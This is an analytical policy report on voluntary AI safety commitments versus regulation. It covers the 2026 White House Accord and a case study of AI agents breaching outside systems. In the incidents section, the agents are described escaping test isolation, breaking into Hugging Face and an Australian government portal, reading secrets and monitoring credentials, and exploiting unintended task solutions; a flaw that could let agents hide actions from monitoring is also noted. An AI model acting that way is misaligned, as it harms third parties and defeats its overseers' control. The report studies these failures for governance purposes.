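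The clauses also make each developer's promises depend on the others'. If each of five developers independently had a 10 percent chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.9⁵). Under clauses like these, that single lapse could release the other four from their promises, so the industry's commitments may last only about as long as its least careful member keeps its own. Officials should therefore not count five frameworks as five independent protections.

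### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that press accounts call either the White House Accord or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both names appear in the full title of the single-page document, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

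The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during both training and use, for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things
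- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports

No agency supervises the companies under the Accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The text also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

Two months later, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, the signatories set deadlines for four goals that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls central. CNA (2026) gives the details from a White House statement.

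| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment in critical areas |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

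These milestones, such as hiring an auditor by the end of December, are more precise than anything in the 2023 promises. The Accord also fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, because most Accord signatories build frontier models themselves.

The milestones do less to make compliance verifiable. None of them gives a date for the first audit or requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin work without knowing which standards to apply. Each company will apparently write those standards itself. An auditor who confirms that a company follows weak internal standards would repeat the mistake of Responsible Care's certification, which checked management systems instead of results.

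Coverage is also narrow. Representatives of Microsoft attended the September meeting, but the company did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a different pledge, the Paris call, which six governments and ten AI companies have backed. The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed it. It is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the call.

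### Arguments for and against the Accord

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. National Law Review gives a practical argument for the same view. Banks and listed companies already rely on internal controls and outside audits, and AI companies know things about their systems that regulators may not. Government rules that prescribed every technical safeguard could be out of date almost immediately.

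Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for Brookings, takes the opposite side. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself." Google and Meta, which signed the Accord, donate to Brookings, so Wheeler is criticizing companies that fund the institution he writes for.

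The principle is too broad as Wheeler states it. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, shows that powerful companies can discipline one another, at least when a strong regulator backs the effort. But his narrower objection is correct, and the December milestones do not resolve it, because the companies still choose the auditor and write the standards. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

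Existing law may provide a little of that enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about their promises, though it cannot use this power to make the promises adequate. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* argued that the 2023 promises would generate documents the agency could use as evidence. By the same reasoning, the FTC would have a plausible case against a company in the Accord that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. It would have a much weaker case against a company that only "aimed to" hold a meeting, and none against one that openly withdrew.

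### What developers asked for in 2026

Some of the companies that made these promises also asked for legislation. Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making the important decisions about AI, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, as Fortune reports. Lawfare quotes his view that AI's risks require both voluntary actions by companies and government actions "that bind everyone", with government intervening "as surgically as possible". He would mostly limit intervention to market failures, which is close to the principle that regulation should be a last resort.

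In June he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", comparable to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). OpenAI published its own blueprint that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the blueprint's three parts. Congress would write the main state AI laws, from California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then bar states from making their own. CAISI, the government's testing body, would become the leading evaluator of frontier models. The government would also strengthen defenses against biological and cyber threats.

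By July, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Company leaders had also asked the G7 governments to share some oversight with them through a joint standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the proposal, provided government and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

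Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, followed the break-in at Hugging Face. It called for developers to slow down until they can credibly control their models, and it made three proposals:

- embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside each company
- common safety standards across the industry, through a new organization that could hold back unsafe models
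- international cooperation that includes China

Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators often have only days to test a finished model, whereas an evaluator working inside the company could watch training, see unpublished test results and notice when managers overrule a safety team.

Nobody has yet settled the terms that will determine whether this works. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks who would select the evaluators and whether an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect everyone. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board compares the proposal to its peer reviews. He expects few companies to lend their best engineers or share their secrets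 outside the company, though he thinks enough other experts are concerned about AI to staff a good system. He also thinks government seems to have lost the ability to make credible threats of intervention, which helped self-regulation work elsewhere.

### Concession or self-interest

Many critics think the developers are asking for rules that would suit them. A Los Angeles Times columnist writes that the industry accepts regulation as long as it designs the rules, and notes that in October Altman wanted a "lighter touch". Altman also said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Ramos suspects that Amodei's proposals are meant to preempt government regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using fear to crush competitors.

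In *Slippery slop*, former FTC chair Lina Khan objects to another part of Amodei's plan, an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. She compares AI self-regulation to Meta's efforts to oversee itself from about 2018, which she thinks the company designed to forestall scrutiny. Her concern about the exemption is sound, because companies allowed to agree on slower releases could also use the agreement to keep prices high. A narrow exemption for sharing safety information would carry less of that risk than one for coordinating release dates.

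A rule can also help large companies by imposing fixed costs. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $500 million. Amodei replies in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Exempting small companies would reduce the problem, though according to Lawfare, startups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden.

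A developer's request for regulation can be both a concession and self-interested. In the earlier game between two developers, each earned 7 when both released early and 10 when both tested thoroughly. Even a selfish developer would ask for a rule that made both of them test, because it would raise both profits. The request would still be genuine evidence that voluntary restraint does not survive competition, because the developer's gain would come from escaping that competition.

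Calls for binding rules are therefore good evidence about the durability of voluntary commitments, especially when they come from a company that has just dropped its own promise to pause, but they are poor evidence about which rule to choose. For example, the first part of OpenAI's blueprint would write state laws into federal law and bar states from making their own. The federal law would bind every American developer to duties that some states have already imposed, which would burden OpenAI little. The bar would stop states from adding stricter duties, which could benefit OpenAI greatly. A legislator can accept the federal duties as a modest improvement in coverage and demand separate reasons for the bar on state laws.

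Opponents of regulation draw a different lesson. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, and that companies will have to frame any sensible approach themselves. Companies do have most of the expertise, but the article also quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that they adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If he is right, a good record under the Accord would partly reflect the threat of regulation, and would not be a reason to remove that threat.

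In *Check Before Launch*, the center-left think tank Third Way accepts that most laboratories cooperate with CAISI's voluntary testing but objects that they can withdraw at any time. Developers that say they want binding rules could answer this objection before any law passes. Each could sign a contract that guarantees its embedded evaluators access for several years, lets them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, and requires the developer to pay a large penalty if it ends the arrangement early. This would still be a non-regulatory response, and it would be little burden to a developer that intended to cooperate anyway.

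## Applying the criteria to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that AI agents they were training or testing had accessed other organizations' computers without permission. The incidents are a good worked example for the seven criteria because the companies had chosen most of the safeguards that failed and most of their responses afterward. The risk to judge is that an agent breaks into someone else's systems while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.

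### The breaches

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they should not |
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
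| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI notices the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and says so publicly |
| July 30 | Anthropic says its models breached three organizations in tests dating back to April |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the Australian agency |
| About September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another one reaches the internet |
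| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, an account on another service, and OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

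In Australia, the agent was researching medical spending when it retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number is hard to interpret because the activity could range from a brief probe to a serious break-in, and because OpenAI found many of the incidents only because it had started looking for them.

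### The delay in disclosure

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, learned of its breach almost 12 weeks late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Stage | Time taken | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Monitoring that flags unauthorized access as it happens |
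| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling victims |
| From the email to someone at the agency reading it | About 36 hours | An inbox that staff check more than once a day |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national security officials | Nine days | A government contact point for AI incidents |

A 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's internal record, would have removed about 26 of the 83 days before the email. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. The company found the incident only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. A duty to report quickly does little to shorten that earlier delay unless the developer also has to monitor its agents closely enough to notice incidents.

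The 29 days are harder to excuse. On September 1, between OpenAI's discovery and its email, chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, says critics faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach at the meeting. OpenAI instead emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. During the delay, the flaw remained in the portal, where anyone else could have found it.

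OpenAI acted far more quickly in July. It linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach quiet. The Australian agency, by contrast, had noticed nothing. Two cases cannot prove that developers disclose faster when the victim already knows, and reviewing billions of runs takes time. But the cases suggest that officials should judge voluntary disclosure mainly by the incidents that victims missed.

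### The outside investigations

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach, although no regulator had ordered it to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, the group that tested Opus 5.5, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They published on August 26, the same day that OpenAI published its technical report. They wrote that, apart from any redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

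That statement makes the report much more credible than a company's account of itself, but the report's scope was narrow. Wijk and colleagues covered June 26 to July 13, a period that began eight days after the Medicare breach and ended before the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own network on July 19. The investigators also set out to understand the agents' behavior, not to judge whether managers should have stopped the tests in June.

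The Decoder reports that METR itself wants more than this and has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days is enough for the narrower investigations that METR suggests could establish the basic facts sooner.

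A second review was less reassuring. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

These investigations are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept scrutiny without a law requiring it, but weaker evidence that it will accept whatever terms the investigators need. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, whereas federal investigators in the United States don't need an airline's permission to examine the wreckage of a crash.

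### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI slowed its work twice. After the Hugging Face breach, it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, another research model gained limited internet access, which OpenAI blamed on a configuration error. The company then suspended training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a new model.

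The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version.

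The pause was meaningful because it somewhat delayed OpenAI's most valuable work despite fierce competition, and it led to repairs that also helped outsiders. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which tests it had to pass before resuming, and whether it had passed them. It announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after resuming, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time.

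On August 26 OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards, and less than four weeks later another model escaped. This shows that OpenAI's confidence in its repairs was a poor guide to whether they would work, although the August measures may have prevented several other escapes.

### What the official inquiries found

Australia's government ordered a rapid review in September, published the review's 18 recommendations on November 10, and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the findings remain secret. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security. Marles said the report showed that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders can't check this claim any better than they can check a developer's claims.

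The recommendations are more cautious than some headlines about them. The third is that the government "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Under another, a company could commit a "failure to prevent" offense if it did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its model. Ministers went further in their announcement and promised a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report quickly or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They plan to introduce the legislation in 2027.

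In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Such a rule would remove the disadvantage faced by developers who disclose break-ins voluntarily.

American inquiries have published less. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. The court cases over the Hugging Face breach remain undecided.

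### The seven criteria applied

| Criterion | What the events show | Strength of the evidence | A defender of voluntary measures | A critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had breaches, and each chose its own response | Moderate | The leading developers took the problem seriously | OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to match these abilities soon |
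| Adequacy | Isolation failed over the summer and again in September | Strong | The damage was small, and each failure led to repairs | The safeguards failed at the one thing they were for |
| Compliance | Few promises were precise enough for anyone to say that a company broke them | Weak | OpenAI stopped the tests, admitted fault and published a long report | It had promised in 2023 to share information about risks, and Australia waited 83 days |
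| Verifiability | Outsiders had six days on site and had not verified later repairs | Strong | No regulator forced OpenAI to let anyone in | OpenAI controlled access and could redact the report |
| Durability | Two developers slowed training, and OpenAI shelved a model | Moderate | They gave up time and revenue without legal compulsion | Each began and ended its pause on its own judgment |
| Speed | Nearly eight weeks passed between the first known escape and the shutdown | Strong | OpenAI reacted much faster in September | The agents needed about three days to compromise Hugging Face |
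| Recoverability | Victims contained the breaches and kept operating | Moderate | Nobody has reported lasting damage | Nobody can recall copied data, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI |

The voluntary measures failed on adequacy and speed. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but they got out more than once. Defenders of these measures are right that the harm was modest, but that was largely because the agents were looking for answers to test questions. Agents with the same access to Hugging Face's production credentials could have done far more damage if their task had led them to.

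OpenAI's safeguards failed the speed criterion, and better technology would not have fixed the problem. One team saw the warning signs in May and June, but the people responsible for responding to incidents in July did not understand what that team had seen. Officials measuring how fast a safeguard can work should include the time it takes for a warning to reach someone with the authority to stop the test.

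The measure comes closer to passing on verifiability, but it still fails. OpenAI allowed more scrutiny than most companies would after such an embarrassing failure, and without it the public would know much less. However, the most important claim now is that the repairs work, and officials have only OpenAI's word for much of that. This is also the easiest shortcoming to correct, because OpenAI could let METR and Redwood test the repairs they asked for and publish the result.

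The evidence on durability is mixed. A developer's decision to shelve a finished model and stop training shows that competitive pressure does not always override caution. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ended its pause to keep up with a rival. But an 11-day pause is weak evidence of what a company would do if making a model safe took six months. Durability remains unproven, so officials have no basis for relying on it.

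Compliance is unproven too, mostly because the promises were vague. The companies' record on recoverability in these incidents is good. Voluntary measures covered the developers whose agents are known to have broken in, but if OpenAI's forecast is right, they will cover a smaller share of capable models every month.

The White House Accord requires its signatories to hire auditors. If those auditors are free to examine incidents and publish what they find, verifiability would improve without a new law, which could change the verdict on that criterion.

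### Binding rules already in force

The critic still has to show that a rule would have done better, and the best evidence is how existing rules have worked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, before any of the known breaches. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The breaches therefore did not happen under a purely voluntary system, and they are also some evidence against this light form of regulation.

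The act also gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which happened here. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. Even if it did, the deadline would not have changed the date of disclosure, because OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection.

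The Medicare breach probably did not qualify for reporting under California's rule. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 27, two weeks before it sent its email, and the report would have gone to California's authorities rather than Australia's. The European Union's reporting duty covers more kinds of harm, but those reports also go to the EU's own authorities, and a reporting rule helps a victim abroad only if it requires the developer to tell the victim.

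Ordinary criminal law was also in force. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply when no person chose the target.

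The rules in force would therefore have changed little. This gives the defender only limited support, because lawmakers wrote those rules for other purposes. A duty to notify every affected organization within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia almost four weeks earlier, and an email would have been enough to comply. A rule like that easily meets the comparative condition.

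### Failures a rule could have prevented

Some of the failures were ordinary engineering errors. Every large company makes configuration mistakes like the one behind the September escape, and no law can eliminate them. The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws, which a regulator inspecting OpenAI in May would have missed too.

Other causes were problems that researchers had not yet understood. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended means, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face breach. The need to give agents an acceptable way to fail seems obvious in hindsight, but a rule written in 2025 would probably not have required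 it.

Decisions by managers and staff are different, because a rule can specify the decision and who must make it. A rule could have required OpenAI to stop any cybersecurity evaluation once agents reached the internet without permission, and to resume only after a senior official had signed off. OpenAI would then have had to stop in late May, when one of its teams saw this happen, or at the latest after the alert of June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The official might still have signed off too easily, but would have had to ask what the other team had seen.

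If most alerts are false, the frequent stops under such a rule would slow useful research, including research on defense, and staff might learn to classify fewer events as escapes. OpenAI could also have adopted the same policy voluntarily, and may have done so since. The case for a rule is strongest for developers that have not yet had a breach of their own to learn from.

Notifying victims is the clearest case, because it requires only a deadline and the victims' contact details, not forecasts or new technology. The failure to notify them promptly and voluntarily weakens the case that non-regulatory responses are sufficient more than the escapes do, since the escapes were hard to prevent and this delay could easily have been avoided.

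### Biological risk and loss of control

| Criterion | Verdict for break-ins by agents | For biological misuse | For loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Incomplete and probably getting worse | Carries over, with worse consequences | Carries over |
| Adequacy | Failed | Does not carry over | Carries over in part |
| Compliance | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Verifiability | Failed | Carries over | Carries over |
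| Durability | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Speed | Failed | Carries over in part | Carries over |
| Recoverability | Good so far | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |

The adequacy verdict provides almost no evidence about the risk from pathogens. The safeguards that failed in 2026 were meant to keep agents inside a test environment, whereas the main safeguards against biological misuse are filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. A developer could be bad at containing agents but good at blocking dangerous answers. The biology trial remains better evidence about biological risk than what happened to Hugging Face.

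The failure of verifiability does carry over, since the same companies decide what outsiders may see about both risks. The lesson about delay also carries over. If a developer needed 54 days to discover that someone had used its model to plan a biological attack, and another 29 to tell the authorities, the attack could be over before the warning arrived. Detection might take even longer than it does for a broken server, which leaves records, because a customer's careful questions may not look unusual. The good result on recoverability does not carry over, because nobody can recall a virus the way Hugging Face could replace its passwords.

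Loss of control is much closer to what happened. The agents evaded their developer's restrictions, worked together and reached credentials for one of the tools OpenAI used to monitor its own security. This is direct evidence that current containment can fail against current models. The agents' conduct was consistent with an excessive determination to finish a test, so it is not evidence that they had lasting aims of their own. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which is apt if it refers only to the failure of containment.

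Officials should be most careful about applying the recoverability verdict to more capable models. OpenAI regained control because the agents ran on its own computers, left records of their reasoning and did not try hard to survive being switched off. A more capable model with a reason to avoid correction might run elsewhere, leave no such records and try harder to survive. The incidents of 2026 therefore show only a minimum for how badly containment can fail.

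## Choosing a response once a gap is shown

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had broken into a health statistics portal. Officials could respond by requiring notice to victims, outside audits of the company's monitoring, or a license to train such agents. The delay shows that voluntary disclosure fell short, but not that any of these rules would work, or which would work best. An official who assumes that a rule must be better because the company did badly commits what Zhang calls a "nirvana" fallacy.

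### Comparing a rule with the next smaller one

Supporters of a rule meet the comparative condition too easily if they compare the rule only with having no rule. They should also compare it with the next smaller measure. The invented figures below apply the earlier break-even formula to a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and assume that each measure includes the benefits of the smaller ones.

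| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Yearly chance of disaster above which it beats no rule | Chance above which it beats the next smaller measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $20 million | 5% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Audits | $200 million | 15% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| Approval before release | $5 billion | 30% | 1.7% | 3.2% |

If the yearly chance of disaster is 2 percent, audits have a net benefit of $2.8 billion and approval before release has a net benefit of $1 billion. Both are better than having no rule, but audits are the better choice because they remove half as much risk as approval for one twenty-fifth of the cost. Approval is better only if the yearly chance is above 3.2 percent.

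The result changes when harm is irreversible. An auditor who reports after a developer has published a model's weights can do little about that model. If audits therefore removed only 6 percent of the risk, approval would be better than audits at about 2 percent.

### Matching the measure to the gap

| Gap | Example | Smallest measure that would close it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Victims don't know that an agent broke into their systems | A duty to tell them and the government by a deadline | Incidents the developer has not noticed |
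| Verification | Officials have only a company's word that its repairs work | Audits by an outside body that can see the evidence | Standards that are too weak |
| Coverage | One capable developer has promised nothing | A common minimum for all developers with equally capable models | Developers beyond the country's reach |
| Irreversible risk | A developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help with a pathogen | Approval before release | Dangers that the tests miss |

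In the pathogen case, five developers have safeguards and a sixth has none. A reporting duty or an audit would only confirm what officials already know about the sixth. The smallest measure that would make it add safeguards is a minimum standard for all developers. If the sixth developer plans to publish its model's weights, penalties after release would come too late, and officials would need the power to stop publication.

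None of these measures supplies missing knowledge. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable agent contained, a law that requires containment can only delay the agent or punish its developer. Research may then be the better use of public money, unless the danger justifies the delay.

A national minimum can reach some foreign developers through their customers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained and tested a model and what dangers they know of. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered, so the government could halt a model's sales by suspending its registration. This would put pressure on foreign companies that want American customers, but it would do little about an attacker who downloads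 a free model and has no reason to consult the register.

Approval before release also depends on tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Hadfield points out that drug regulators can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run a trial, whereas methods for testing AI are still largely improvised. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 20 percent of the safe ones. Officials would hold back 23 models, 19 of them safe, and let one dangerous model through. That may be acceptable if a wrongly flagged model waits two weeks for a better test, but much less so if it waits a year.

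### Regulatory markets

Governments often know what result they want from AI developers but not how to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the result and leave the methods to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools without AI already do.
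2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, tests the developer's models and penalizes violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators and suspends or revokes the license of any that fall short.

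A developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government. Because developers must take part, this arrangement is regulation, even though private companies carry out most of it.

The design is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough, and when they leave the rules to industry, companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield compares the private regulators to FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator. FINRA has no competitors, but she wants several private regulators to compete so that they have a reason to invest in better and cheaper ways of testing AI.

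The main objection is that private regulators might compete by being lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, argues that they would not compete on how well they meet public goals, because all must meet the outcomes the government sets to keep their licenses. Hadfield adds that a regulator caught failing would lose all its customers at once.

That threat works only if the government can tell when a private regulator is failing. Suppose a license is worth V to its holder, leniency brings in extra profit g each year, and the government detects leniency with probability q each year. The private regulator gains nothing from leniency when

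q × V > g

If a regulator would gain $20 million a year from leniency (g) and lose $500 million if caught (V), its yearly chance of being caught (q) must be more than 4 percent to make leniency unprofitable. The government could see a regulator's results within months for payment fraud, but for pathogens a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records for decades. If the only sign of leniency were a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year, the expected penalty would be $5 million a year and leniency would pay. If government testers checked a sample of models and caught a lenient regulator one year in five, the expected penalty would be $100 million a year, more than the regulator would gain.

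The proposal therefore still needs expert government testers. Hadfield accepts that its integrity "rests entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators, but she expects this to be easier than regulating developers directly, partly because there would probably be fewer private regulators than developers. That may be true of AI used in hiring or banking, but at the frontier several private regulators may have only half a dozen developers to share. Each regulator might have two customers and could hardly afford to lose either, and the government might hesitate to close a regulator if its customers had no other regulator to use.

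### Ball's opt-in certification

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, would let developers decide whether to take part. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this sequence:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private certifiers with technical expertise and independence from industry.
2. A developer that wants certification chooses a certifier and meets the safety and security standards it publishes.
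3. The certifier audits the developer once a year.
4. While certified, the developer is protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission regularly reviews the certifiers and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations.

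Joining is voluntary, so this is closer to a non-regulatory response, but it needs a new statute and takes away some victims' right to sue. The protection doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models. If an agent escaped from a certified developer's test environment and broke into another company, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim could still sue.

Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of a technology that others build on. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that a company selling general intelligence could foresee almost any misuse of it. He also notes that victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But he acknowledges that industries like telephone service are often among the most heavily regulated in America, which weakens the phone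 company comparison as an argument for protecting AI developers under a voluntary scheme.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier here too. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a certifier's license, all its customers lose their legal protection, so a careful developer would avoid a certifier that also approves careless ones. He calls this a "blunt instrument", and the commission may hesitate to use it because it would punish several companies for one company's failure. The commission might also discover the leniency only after someone had been hurt. And Ball's certifiers would write their own standards, at least at first, so the government would have no agreed outcome to judge them by.

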